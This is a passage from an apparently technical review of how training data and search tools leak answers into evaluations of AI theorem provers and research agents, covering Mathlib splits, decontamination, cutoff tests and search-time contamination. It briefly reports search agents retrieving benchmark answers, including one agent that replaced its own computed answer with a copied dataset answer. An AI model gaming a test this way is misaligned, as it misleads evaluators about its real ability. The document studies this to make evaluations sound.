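A retrieved lemma can help the model recall a proof it saw in training. Suppose a model has trained on the Isabelle tutorial and is given the goal `rev (rev xs) = xs`. It may not reproduce the tutorial's proof from the goal alone. If the retriever adds `rev_app`, the prompt looks more like the tutorial, where that lemma comes before the theorem, and the model is more likely to produce the tutorial's proof. Retrieving `rev_app` is legitimate, but part of the gain from retrieval would then come from recall. Turning retrieval off would not reveal this, because the solve rate would fall whether the lemma had supplied a missing fact or only helped the model recall the proof.

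### Splitting a library into training and test theorems

Researchers who train their own prover can control at least part of what it learns. For their 2023 benchmark, Yang and colleagues took 98,734 theorems and their proofs from 3,384 Mathlib files. They used 94,734 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 for testing.

The simplest way to choose the test theorems is at random, which keeps each one's own proof out of the training data but usually leaves in the proofs of similar theorems nearby. Mathlib often has blocks of similar theorems, such as the two about quaternions that share the proof `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. With 96% of the theorems in the training set, when a test theorem is one of such a pair, the other theorem will be in the training set about 96% of the time, and the model can solve the test theorem by repeating that theorem's proof.

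Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split, called `novel_premises`. The reference proof of every test theorem *t* has to use at least one premise that no training proof uses:

```
premises(t) ⊄ union of premises(s) over all training theorems s
```

If one of the quaternion theorems is in the training set, both `conj_mul` and `conj_conj` have appeared in a training proof. The other theorem then has no new premise, so it has to go into the training set too.

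They trained ReProver separately on each split. The table also includes `tidy`, a Lean tactic that tries a fixed set of heuristics, and GPT-4, which proposed tactics without seeing any examples.

| Prover | Random split | `novel_premises` | Share of the random-split rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% | 26% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% | 49% |
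| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% | 51% |

The theorems in the second test are clearly harder. The success rate of `tidy`, which learns nothing from any training set, fell by more than three quarters, so ReProver's fall from 51.2% to 26.3% cannot all be attributed to memorization. The theorems are harder partly because the second test excludes every theorem whose reference proof cites no premise, and a tactic can prove many of those without being given a lemma.

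This makes it hard to tell how much memorization contributed. ReProver without retrieval lost more percentage points than `tidy` (24.4 against 18.5), but proportionally it lost much less.

The results for the retriever alone are more informative, because a simple keyword search, which involves no training, did almost equally well on both splits. Its top ten results contained 17.2% of the needed premises on the random split and 15.5% on the harder one. The trained retriever fell from 38.4% to 27.6%, and training on similar proofs probably explains much of this larger drop.

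Retrieval added 3.6 percentage points to ReProver's solve rate on the random split and 3.1 on the harder split, so its benefit does not seem to depend much on whether the model had trained on similar proofs.

A cleaner way to measure the effect of training is to train two versions of a prover and test both on the same theorems. Thompson and colleagues did this with Rango. Without retrieval, the version whose training data included other files from the test projects had a solve rate 7.6 percentage points higher.

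Splitting Mathlib for the final stage of training also doesn't keep test proofs out of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. This was a minor problem for ReProver, which Yang and colleagues built on a small general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics. It is a bigger problem for provers built on current language models, which have probably already been trained on much of Mathlib.

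### Holding out whole files and groups of variants

Because similar theorems tend to be in the same file, another solution is to hold out entire files. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this when testing DAPS, a program that selects premises using Mathlib's dependency graph. They tested it on 1,000 theorems chosen at random and on another 1,000 from files they had kept out of training.

The stricter test was not consistently harder. DAPS's top 16 results contained 66.0% of the needed premises for the random theorems and 78.7% for those from held-out files. For MePo, a selector that uses fixed rules and no training, that share fell from 14.1% to 8.0%. The share of DAPS's 16 results that the proof used also fell, from 37.6% to 32.5%. A likely explanation is that the theorems in the held-out files need fewer premises, which makes it easier to find all of them. As with `novel_premises`, the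 two tests differ in more than their exposure to leakage.

Information could also leak more directly in this experiment. Chen and colleagues describe a text encoder whose input includes each declaration's name, statement and proof. Including the proof is reasonable for a premise, which already has one. But if the encoder also receives the proof of the theorem in the query, the query contains the names of the premises that DAPS is supposed to find. Holding out files would not prevent this. The description makes no exception for queries, so the code is worth checking.

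The choice of unit matters even more when a dataset contains many versions of one proof. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) started with correct proofs of 39,492 theorems and damaged them, for example by replacing one tactic or lemma with a similar one. This gave them 260,125 broken proofs, or about 6.6 per theorem. The model's task is to restore the proof after seeing Lean's error message.

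All broken proofs of a theorem have the same correct proof as their answer. If 90% of the broken proofs were randomly assigned to training, a test item with five others for the same theorem would have a 99.999% chance of having at least one of them in training. Wang and colleagues avoided this by assigning all broken proofs of a theorem to the same part of the split. They also renamed every theorem `lean_problem` so that the model could not use a familiar name to recall a proof.

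Their method still depends on recognizing which theorems are the same. About 40% of the theorems come from Herald, a collection of fragments from the middle of Mathlib proofs, and two fragments of one proof may count as two theorems. Another 24% come from Lean Workbook, where Ye and colleagues found many restatements. Grouping by the original entry would not put them together.

### Removing benchmark problems from the training data

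When the test is an existing benchmark, developers can search their training data for its problems and delete them, a process called decontamination. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a search in detail in *daVinci-Prover*. They trained Qwen3.5 models on 33.7 billion tokens of mathematical and Lean material before the final stage of training and tested them on several Lean benchmarks.

For Lean code, the researchers removed comments and proofs, leaving only the theorem statements. They then standardized the characters, split each statement into tokens, replaced the theorem's name with a neutral one and looked for exact matches with benchmark problems. To avoid false alarms on short, generic statements, they confirmed a match automatically if the statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. They also confirmed shorter matches if the original texts were identical or a record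 linked the training example to the benchmark. For problems in ordinary language, they required an exact match of the whole statement and at least 12 content tokens.

They found 29 of the 2,137 benchmark problems in their data.

| Benchmark | Problems found | Total problems |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (school competitions) | 16 | 244 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 9 | 360 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 2 | 186 |
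| ProverBench | 1 | 325 |
| PutnamBench | 1 | 672 |
| FATE (algebra) | 0 | 350 |

For each match, Zhu and colleagues deleted the entire training example, including every piece they had cut it into and every repeated copy. Deleting only the matching piece could have left the rest of the proof behind, as with PROMISE's stored proof states.

The matches made up at most 0.034% of the tokens, but that figure doesn't measure their possible effect on the scores. On MiniF2F, the extra training raised the smaller model's solve rate from 92.6% to 93.9%, a gain of three problems. If the 16 problems found in the data had stayed in, they could easily have accounted for that gain, although the model would probably have solved most of them anyway.

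The length requirement leaves a gap. One MiniF2F problem, `mathd_numbertheory_229`, consists of the statement

```
(5^30) % 7 = 1
```

which means that 5 to the power of 30 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Even with the keyword and the name, this is well under 20 tokens. If the same statement appeared in the training data under another name, the search for Lean code would not confirm it automatically. The list theorem `rev_rev` is also too short. A minimum length makes sense for counting overlaps, since short matches may be coincidences. It makes less sense for deciding what to delete, because removing a few harmless examples from 33.7 billion tokens costs almost nothing.

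Exact matching also misses statements with renamed variables, because the method replaces only the theorem's name. Zhu and colleagues set approximate matches aside for manual review and did not count them, so 29 is a lower bound.

Many developers search for shared n-grams instead. This catches small changes in wording but also flags unrelated Lean theorems that open with the same assumptions. It can miss restatements, too. Ye and colleagues' judges flagged about a quarter of the held-out theorems even after such a search.

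The daVinci-Prover search covers only the data that Zhu and colleagues added, which is its largest gap. Qwen3.5 had already been pretrained on data they did not control, which may include the benchmarks. This matters more for the solve rates than for the gain from the extra training, since the models with and without that training started from the same pretrained model. A score of 93.9% on MiniF2F could be partly due to pretraining contamination even if Zhu and colleagues introduced none themselves.

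### Comparing the model's proofs with known ones

Outside researchers can rarely search a model's pretraining data, so they have to argue from the model's behavior. Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) did this for their prover COPRA in *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*. COPRA prompts GPT-4 for one tactic at a time, runs the tactic in Lean, and includes any error message in the next prompt. It solved 75 of the 244 problems in MiniF2F's test set.

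Thakur and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out contamination, but they give several reasons to think it had little effect. One is that GPT-4 solved only 13.5% of the problems when it had to write whole proofs from a few examples, while COPRA solved 26.6% even without retrieval. They would have expected GPT-4 to do better by itself if it had memorized the answers. This is weak evidence, because a model that partly remembered a proof might know the main idea but get the Lean syntax wrong, and COPRA's error messages would then help it write a valid proof.

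Thakur and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on pairs of proof states and tactics, and that COPRA's prompts show only the current goal after the first step. But the first prompt contains the whole problem, and many MiniF2F problems need only one or two tactics. A model could also benefit from having read a solution in ordinary language. Thakur and colleagues themselves say, when discussing other provers, that a language model has probably seen correct informal proofs of these problems.

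The COPRA paper's strongest evidence comes from comparing COPRA's proofs with those in the MiniF2F repository. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for *Lean-STaR*, a model that writes a short explanation before each tactic. The table divides the problems by the length of their known proof.

| Known proof | COPRA: solved | COPRA: exact matches | Lean-STaR: solved | Lean-STaR: exact matches |
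|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple tactic | 25 of 25 | 17 | 25 of 25 | 6 |
| Two tactics | 14 of 16 | 5 | 17 of 18 | 0 |
| Longer or more complex | 17 of 39 | 0 | 22 of 39 | 1 |
| None in the repository | 19 of 164 | – | 48 of 162 | – |

The matches in the first row are weak evidence because each of those proofs is a single standard tactic, such as `linarith`, that many people would try first. The 17 longer proofs by COPRA are much better evidence, and none of them matches the known proof. Some differences are large. For example, the repository's proof for the remainder of 5^30 is more than ten lines long, while COPRA's is the single tactic `norm_num`.

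Thakur and colleagues slightly overstate how many of COPRA's proofs are new. They report about 92% after setting aside the simple cases, though their table gives 53 of 58, or 91%. They removed only the one-tactic proofs that matched the known proof and kept the eight that didn't. Leaving out all 25 one-tactic proofs gives 45 of 50, or 90%. Of those 50 problems, 19 had no known proof to match. COPRA reproduced the known proof in five of the other 31, and all five proofs were two tactics long.

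The numbers for Lean-STaR don't add up. Lin and colleagues list 112 solved problems and seven exact matches but count only 90 proofs as distinct, leaving 15 in neither group. Even for the 48 problems with no known proof, they count only 43 distinct proofs. The conclusion that few proofs match is probably still right. The one match with a longer proof deserves a closer look because it is the least likely to be a coincidence.

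Lin and colleagues also argue that training on Mathlib and testing on MiniF2F is standard practice, and that the developers of their base model tested on MiniF2F too. This is little evidence that the model had not seen the benchmark. A popular benchmark has more copies online, which makes accidental exposure more likely.

A more worrying pattern in the same table is that COPRA solved 70% of the problems with a known Lean proof and only 12% of the others. Contamination would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in difficulty, since people tend to formalize the easy proofs first.

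ReProver is a useful comparison because it is a small model trained on Mathlib and is less likely to have memorized MiniF2F. Thakur and colleagues' figures imply that it solved 47 of the 80 problems with a known proof (59%) and 14 of the 164 without one (9%), which is almost the same gap as COPRA's. COPRA solved 19% more problems than ReProver in the first group and 36% more in the second. If COPRA's advantage came from memorized proofs in the repository, its lead would more likely be larger in the first group. The 36% lead is a difference of only five problems, but this comparison supports Thakur and colleagues' conclusion better than most of their own arguments do.

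It does not address informal solutions, which exist for competition problems whether or not they have a Lean proof. COPRA's best version first has GPT-4 write an informal proof, then adds it to the prompt. With the same limit on queries, this raised the number of solved problems only from 71 to 73. So even if GPT-4 was reproducing published solutions at that step, writing them out helped very little. GPT-4 could still have used memorized solutions when choosing tactics.

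The comparison also covers only MiniF2F. Thakur and colleagues tested COPRA on 118 theorems from CompCert, the verified compiler, and it solved 57 of them with retrieval. Each of those theorems has a public human proof, so comparing COPRA's proofs with the human ones would have been a stronger test for copying.

### Probing for memorized text

A membership inference test tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It usually measures the probability the model assigns to each successive word. If the model predicts a reference proof much more confidently than similar proofs that cannot have been in its training data, it has probably memorized the reference proof.

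This test works poorly on short Lean proofs. A good model may assign high probability to `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]` simply because it is the obvious way to prove the theorem. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

Arbitrary choices in a proof would be more revealing. The repository's proof about 5 to the power of 30 names its intermediate results `five_to_thirty_is_one` and `break_power`, but Lean would accept any other names. If a model wrote `break_power` when the name was not in its prompt, it would very likely have met this proof in training. A tester could collect such names from reference proofs and search for them in a prover's output. This would catch some copies that a comparison of whole proofs misses, such as one that keeps the names but changes a single tactic.

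A related method, influence functions, estimates which training documents contributed most to an answer. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) applied it to research papers known to be in a model's training data. For questions copied from a paper with some words blanked out, the paper ranked among the most influential documents. For new questions that a language model wrote based on the same papers, the source was much harder to identify. A search for memorized text can therefore fail even when the source is known to be in the training data.

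### Renaming and altering problems

Another approach is to change a problem and see whether the score falls. If a model solves the original but fails on an equivalent version, it may have relied on the original wording.

The theorem names in MiniF2F are an obvious thing to change. The name `aime_1990_p4` identifies the competition, year and problem number, which is enough for a person to look up the published solution. A whole-proof prover is normally given this name, but a step-by-step prover that receives only the proof state is not, because the proof state contains just the goal and its assumptions.

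Renaming every theorem `lean_problem`, as Wang and colleagues did, removes this clue. To measure how much the clue helps, a tester would have to run the same prover on the same problems with both the original and the neutral names. Such a test is more reliable in Lean than in ordinary language, where rewording a problem may make it clearer or harder. In Lean, a program can rename the theorem, its variables and its assumptions without error and without changing the mathematics.

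The test would need several attempts per problem, since a prover's results vary from run to run. An unchanged score would not rule out contamination, because a model that has learned the proof well may still recognize the formula.

Changing a constant goes further, but the altered theorem may be false or need a different proof. For `(5^30) % 7 = 1`, replacing 30 with 36 keeps the statement true, because `5^6` leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, and so does any power of `5^6`. Replacing 30 with 31 makes the statement false. Testers therefore need a proof of each altered theorem, or at least a reason to think it is about as hard as the original.

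Zhang and colleagues found a similar result on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Models did worse on problems published after their training data ended, but this difference disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems without changing the solutions. The models had apparently benefited from the familiar wording of the older problems.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

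The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. A model cannot have learned a proof that appeared later, which is why many researchers compare scores on problems from before and after the cutoff.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, made this comparison with 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025. Three models wrote proofs in ordinary language, and experts graded them from 0 to 7. Each model scored lower on average on problems that appeared after its cutoff. Ma and colleagues suggest contamination or difficulty with new problems as possible explanations.

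The mix of competitions could also affect the comparison between old and new problems. The models averaged 3.09 on problems from the Putnam competition and 1.26 on those used to select the US olympiad team. If Putnam problems made up a smaller share of the newer set, the average would fall even with no old problems in the training data. Comparing old and new problems from the same competition would remove this effect, but with 145 problems in total, some groups would be very small.

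*Test of Time* raises a more basic objection. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. They had a language model use some of these to write 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer that takes at least five steps to reach, and tested eight models with different training cutoffs. If training on the older papers had helped the models, they should have scored lower on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. Instead, their average score on those questions was 2.2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8.

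They then made a different kind of question from similar papers, removing five important terms from each abstract and asking the models to fill them in. This time, scores fell after the cutoff. The drop was between 3.5 and 5.3 points for three models on an earlier collection of mathematics papers, and smaller, between 0.7 and 2.3 points, on 400 papers from their own collection.

So a cutoff test may find or miss contamination depending on how the tester writes the questions. Remembering the exact abstract helps a model answer the fill-in questions, but the longer questions require it to work something out from a theorem it may have read in different words.

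Zhang and colleagues' result does not establish whether training on the older papers helped the models. The models scored higher on the newer papers, which training cannot explain. The newer questions were probably somewhat easier, and that difference could hide a small benefit from contamination.

A theorem taken directly from Mathlib is the closest parallel to a fill-in question for formal provers, because the model may have seen the exact statement followed by its proof. A competition problem translated into Lean is more like a rewritten question, at least if the model has seen only the informal solution. Contamination might therefore raise scores more on Mathlib theorems than on newly translated problems, though *Test of Time* did not include experiments with proof assistants.

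A comparison prover can help separate contamination from difficulty, as Tactician did when Thompson and colleagues tested Rango on newer projects. There was no sign of contamination in Rango's solve rate on those projects, and the only hint of it was Rango's smaller lead over Tactician.

### Theorems that are too new to memorize

A tester can choose theorems that the model is unlikely to have seen, instead of trying to detect contamination. miniCTX is a Lean benchmark that takes theorems from recent projects and supplies the material that comes before them. LemmaBench takes lemmas from recent mathematics papers and restates them to make sense on their own. Both can give a proper solve rate because the tester chooses the theorems before knowing which ones the model will solve.

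The protection weakens as newer models come out. A theorem from 2024 was new to a model with a 2023 cutoff, but a model from late 2026 may well have trained on the theorem's proof. The benchmark's developers have to keep adding theorems, and each model's score should include only those from after its cutoff. Two models' scores may then come from different theorems, which brings back the problem of unequal difficulty.

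A recent date also doesn't guarantee that the mathematics is new. A lemma in a 2026 paper may unknowingly restate an old result, and a Lean project may formalize a textbook in the model's training data. The new paper or project also usually contains the proof, which the model can't have learned in training but may find if it searches the web during the test.

Problems that nobody has solved avoid both difficulties. AI systems proved several long-standing open problems in 2026, and in those cases there was no complete proof to memorize or retrieve. Earlier papers may have supplied many of the ideas, as they would for a human mathematician. These successes are the clearest evidence that AI can prove theorems without having seen the answer, but they don't provide a solve rate, because developers choose which problems to attempt and mostly publish the ones they solve. Measuring one would require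 developers to list the problems in advance, say how much computing time each would get, and report every failure.

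## Provers that search libraries and the web themselves

A tester who controls the retrieval corpus can clean it before the test. This is much harder when the model writes its own queries. The tester can't clean the whole web, and even in a fixed library the model may describe the target in words the tester did not expect. A filter therefore has to check every search result, file and web page before the model reads it.

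Provers that work this way, usually called agents, can have several kinds of tool:

| Tool | How it could reveal the target | What the tester has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Search commands in the proof assistant, such as Lean's `exact?` | Finds a loaded theorem that states the target | The theorems loaded in the session |
| Semantic search engines, such as LeanSearch v2 | Finds the target's library entry from a description | The search index and every list of results |
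| File access | Opens the source file with the reference proof | All files on the machine, including old versions |
| Web search | Finds an online copy of the library, a paper or a posted solution | Every page the agent opens |

A single unfiltered tool can expose the target proof even if every other tool is filtered. If the search engine hides `reverse_reverse` but the model can read Mathlib's files, a text search of those files will find the proof. Lean's `#print` command can also display the stored proof object of a loaded theorem.

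### A test theorem that the library already contains

The CombiBench problem `brualdi_ch14_33` concerns the cycle type of a permutation, which is the list of its cycle lengths. For example, the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and swaps 4 and 5, has cycles of lengths 3 and 2. The inverse goes around each cycle in the opposite direction, so the lengths stay the same.

Turning this argument into a Lean proof from scratch would take some work, but Mathlib's lemma differs from the target only in the order of the two sides:

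```
target:         σ.cycleType = σ⁻¹.cycleType
cycleType_inv:  σ⁻¹.cycleType = σ.cycleType
```

The command `rw [Equiv.Perm.cycleType_inv]` replaces the right side of the target with the left side, and Lean closes the goal because both sides are now identical. In the run that Ye and colleagues print, the model Kimi-K2.6 found this proof in one call. Their system gives the model a short list of Mathlib theorems, but the proof does not show whether the model found the lemma there, remembered it, or guessed its name from the statement.

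Whether this is a leak depends on what the benchmark should measure. Citing the library is the right choice in a real Lean project. But if the score should estimate how well a prover handles combinatorial facts that nobody has formalized, the library entry gives away the whole proof. Nobody broke a rule, so this is probably best described as a badly chosen test item. Ye and colleagues write that CombiBench proofs usually rest on an explicit construction or a count, and this proof needs neither.

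Another CombiBench problem states that the greatest common divisor of two Fibonacci numbers *F*(*m*) and *F*(*n*) is *F*(gcd(*m*, *n*)), which is also a library identity. The open-weight models in the study solved only seven CombiBench problems, so at least two of the seven were already in the library.

A problem from the 1977 Putnam competition is harder to classify. The target is that, for a prime *p*, the binomial coefficients C(*pm*, *pn*) and C(*m*, *n*) leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The accepted proof uses a lemma known as Lucas's theorem:

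```
C(a, b) ≡ C(a mod p, b mod p) · C(a div p, b div p)   (mod p)
```

With *a* = *pm* and *b* = *pn*, both remainders are 0, so the first factor is C(0, 0) = 1 and the second is C(*m*, *n*). Citing the theorem leaves almost nothing to prove, though few mathematicians would object to citing one this well known.

A tester could find the clearest cases of leakage in advance by running `exact?` on every problem and looking up each statement in a semantic search engine. Reporting these problems separately seems better than hiding the lemmas, because other parts of the library may depend on them. A problem that every system solves does not affect the ranking, but a leaked problem matters when only some systems can search the library. Each CombiBench problem is worth about one percentage point, which was also the gap between the top two systems in Ye and colleagues' main comparison.

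### A search engine inside the proving loop

LeanGraphSearch, the search tool in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (October 2026), covers 310,579 Mathlib declarations. It starts with the 50 declarations closest in meaning to the query, then follows their references to other definitions and lemmas. This can find a useful lemma that is worded differently from the query.

The tool follows references using personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. At every step, each declaration passes its score to the declarations it references, while 15% of the total goes back to the original matches. A language model then rescores the best candidates against the query, and the tool returns 50.

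The prover, Gemini 3.1 Pro, makes one attempt at a theorem and can then revise it up to 31 times. It can send five queries before each revision, so a single theorem may involve 155 queries and 7,750 results (including duplicates), too many to check by hand.

Fifty of the 210 test problems are Mathlib theorems from a benchmark called MathlibMPR-Prop. The paper describes no step that removes them from the search index. It mentions removing self-references, but this means links from a declaration to itself in the graph. The prompt forbids using "the theorem being defined as its own proof", which does not clearly rule out citing the same theorem under its library name. The automatic checks look for placeholders, new axioms and changes to the surrounding file. The benchmark's creators may have addressed this leakage risk, for example by choosing theorems missing from the indexed version of Mathlib.

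If the targets are in the index, the model will very likely find them. In a separate test, the tool's top 50 results included the right declaration for 89.9% of 810 queries, each of which described one Mathlib declaration.

The proving results are therefore worth checking for signs of a leak. This table shows how many problems the prover solved within the full budget when it searched only after a failed attempt and kept no memory of earlier failures.

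| Benchmark | Problems | No search | LeanSearch v2 | LeanGraphSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathlibMPR-Prop | 50 | 23 | 39 | 41 |
| FATE-H (graduate algebra) | 100 | 47 | 70 | 71 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench (olympiad problems) | 60 | 24 | 27 | 31 |

LeanGraphSearch added 36 percentage points on the Mathlib theorems, 24 on FATE-H and 12 on the olympiad problems. A leak would produce this pattern, but so would Mathlib proofs' heavy reliance on other Mathlib lemmas.

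The timing is better evidence. If a search had returned the target in a form the prover could cite, the prover should have finished within a revision or two, but 18 of the 50 Mathlib theorems were still unsolved after eight turns. In one of the paper's examples, the prover succeeded only in round 10, after combining several lemmas from measure theory. Most of the targets were therefore probably not readily available, though this does not rule out a leak for some of the theorems solved early. Checking the stored search results and proofs would settle the question, and is practical with only 50 theorems.

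Leakage is less likely to distort the comparison between the two search engines than the measured gain over no search. LeanGraphSearch builds on the data released with LeanSearch v2, so any target in that data was available to both engines.

Even if a filter deleted the target from the results of a tool like this, the target could still affect how the other results are ranked. Suppose the target is the only match for a query and references three lemmas, which reference nothing further. If the scores add up to 1, PageRank gives the target 0.54 and each lemma 0.15. Once the filter deletes the target, its three lemmas have the highest graph scores, so the prompt contains the premises of the reference proof.

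In a real search, the effect would be weaker because the search starts from 50 matches and the final ranking gives the graph score little weight. The effect also depends on whether the graph includes references from proofs as well as from statements. The paper describes this as a setting but does not make clear which option the experiments used. A careful tester would remove the target and everything that depends on it before building the graph.

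### Tests that forbid searching

In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) forbid code search, retrieval and browsing during the test. They had GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and propose small facts that mathematicians take for granted but the library seems to lack. After filtering, 4,028 statements remained.

They give three reasons for the closed-book rule. It separates the model's ability from the quality of its search tool, limits the cost of testing expensive models, and gives a conservative estimate of what the models can do. Preventing leakage is not among the reasons, and was a smaller concern to begin with because the statements were supposed to be new and came without reference proofs.

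Some of the statements may already be in Mathlib. Liu and colleagues removed 289 statements that Lean's general-purpose tactic `aesop` could prove immediately, but they acknowledge that restatements of existing theorems may remain. When they submitted six of the lemmas to Mathlib, the maintainers merged three and rejected one as redundant.

A closed-book rule still lets a model cite library theorems it has memorized. A model that can recall the name `cycleType_inv` would prove `brualdi_ch14_33` just as easily without a search tool. GPT-5.1's main weakness on the MathlibLemma benchmark was citing lemmas that do not exist, which a search tool could often prevent. The score therefore depends partly on how well a model recalls Mathlib's names, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule mixes reasoning with recall.

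The best single model, GPT-5.1 with a low reasoning setting, solved 19.4% of the statements, and all seven models together solved 37.4%. Human experts with access to Mathlib, AI assistance and search tools proved 107 of 138 sampled statements that every model had failed on, but it is unclear how much the search tools contributed.

The rule has become more important since the benchmark's release. Liu and colleagues published 1,506 machine-checked proofs on GitHub, so an agent with web access could now look up proofs for about 37% of the benchmark.

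### When an agent finds the test itself

Studies of agents that answer questions by searching the web give some idea of how often this happens. Han and colleagues, who named the problem search-time contamination in 2025, tested three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

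When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. In one case, an agent had calculated its own answer but replaced it with the one in the dataset. A 15-point fall on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by only half a point. The effect also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

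A visit to Hugging Face does not prove that the agent saw the answer, and copies can also turn up on other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of leakage:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include a web address that points to the benchmark or to a site likely to hold its questions. A program compares the addresses with a list of patterns, including dataset names and general words such as "quiz" and "test".
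- In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page with the question's wording or source passage, but without the answer. The program finds the longest piece of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length.
- In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether this is the case. On 160 questions that people had also checked, it found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

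They tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and biological questions. Combining their reported subgroups gives the agent's accuracy with and without an exposed answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer exposed | Accuracy when exposed | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 95% | 85% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 97% | 91% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 42 | 98% | 94% |
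| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 74% | 40% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 89% | 76% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 3 | 100% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the maximum on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, and its accuracy on questions whose search results included no suspicious web address, 20.8%. But the agent saw the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so exposed answers can account for at most two percentage points. The rest may come from differences in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

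MedMCQA gives a better estimate because it has far more exposed answers. If the questions with exposed answers were otherwise as easy as the rest, exposure added about 2.5 points to the score. Web search raised the score by 15 points in total, so most of that gain came from something other than exposure.

Frequent exposure to answers can inflate a score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

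### What carries over to proofs

Leakage is an even greater risk for Mathlib theorems than for medical exam questions. On the medical benchmark with the most leakage, the agent found explicit answers to about a quarter of the questions. Every Mathlib theorem is online with its proof, so an agent with unrestricted web access could in principle find all the proofs.

The closest parallel to a Lean search engine is Valyu, a research agent that uses curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. It found no exposed answers on 100 MedQA questions. But Wang and colleagues report frequent leakage on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, though they give two figures: 78% of questions in the main text and 65 of 100 in the appendix. A prover that searches only Mathlib may likewise encounter little leakage on competition problems but a lot on theorems from Mathlib.

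The three levels need some adjustment for proofs. Finding the question without its answer did not consistently help in the medical tests, but in Lean, finding the target's statement in the loaded library can be enough, because the prover can cite it without seeing the proof. Leaks are also harder to detect in proofs. Wang and colleagues instructed their judge to require long stretches of identical text, which would miss a target with renamed variables or different notation.

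A published proof is often harder to use than a published answer. An agent can copy the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but a Lean proof has to work with the tester's version of the library, where some names may have changed. If the proof is in ordinary language, the agent has to translate it into Lean. An incorrect proof also does less damage than an incorrect answer key, because the kernel rejects it and the agent can try again.

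The inflation is unlikely to be the same size in theorem proving. Gemini could gain almost nothing from the exposed MedQA answers because it already knew nearly all of them. A prover that can solve only a few theorems in a hard benchmark could gain much more from finding the proofs.

### Limiting what an agent can find

Blocking particular sites is easy but leaves other copies available. Han and colleagues found that overall scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell only modestly when they blocked Hugging Face, and they suspect that papers, blogs and mirror sites also leak answers. Provers can find solutions in research papers too. A paper by Ye and colleagues prints complete Lean proofs of 11 benchmark problems, including `brualdi_ch14_33`, so blocking the benchmark's own site would not be enough.

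Date limits on web searches are also unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on forecasting questions, where the agent should see only pages from before a cutoff. The searches returned pages with major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. Pages directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Even a perfect date limit would do little to hide the proofs of most library theorems, because those proofs have been in textbooks for decades.

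An offline copy of the library, frozen before anyone added the target, is a stronger remedy for formal proofs. The search index, documentation, source files and compiled library should all come from that version, and the agent should have no network access or version history. Otherwise, the agent could find the target in a newer index, for example. Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents in the same isolated environment, which also makes their scores easier to compare. Freezing the library removes some helper lemmas, and the model may try to use names that were introduced later.

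Logging every query and result lets testers find leaks afterwards and recalculate the score, though it does not prevent them. Commercial research agents often show only a summary and a list of web addresses, which is not enough for such a check. Sharing full logs can also spread the answers they contain. Han and colleagues put their logs behind a form that asks for contact details, but anyone with access could still post a copy elsewhere, as has happened with test sets.

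A private test set keeps the agent from finding a page that lists the test problems with their solutions. It does not help if the theorem is already in the library or a textbook, so a private version of `brualdi_ch14_33` would be just as easy. An agent with web access may also send the private statements to outside search services in its queries, and after that the test is no longer fully private.

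## Measuring how far a leak raises the score

Suppose that a leak reaches the prompt for a share *L* of the target theorems. Let *p* be the prover's solve rate without the leak and *q* its solve rate when the leaked material is in the prompt. The measured score is an average over both groups of theorems:

```
measured score = (1 - L)·p + L·q
inflation      = measured score - p = L·(q - p)
```

If *L* is 10%, *p* is 40% and *q* is 95%, the measured score is 45.5% and the inflation is 5.5 points. The inflation cannot exceed *L*, so a leak that affects 1% of the targets cannot explain a gain of five points.

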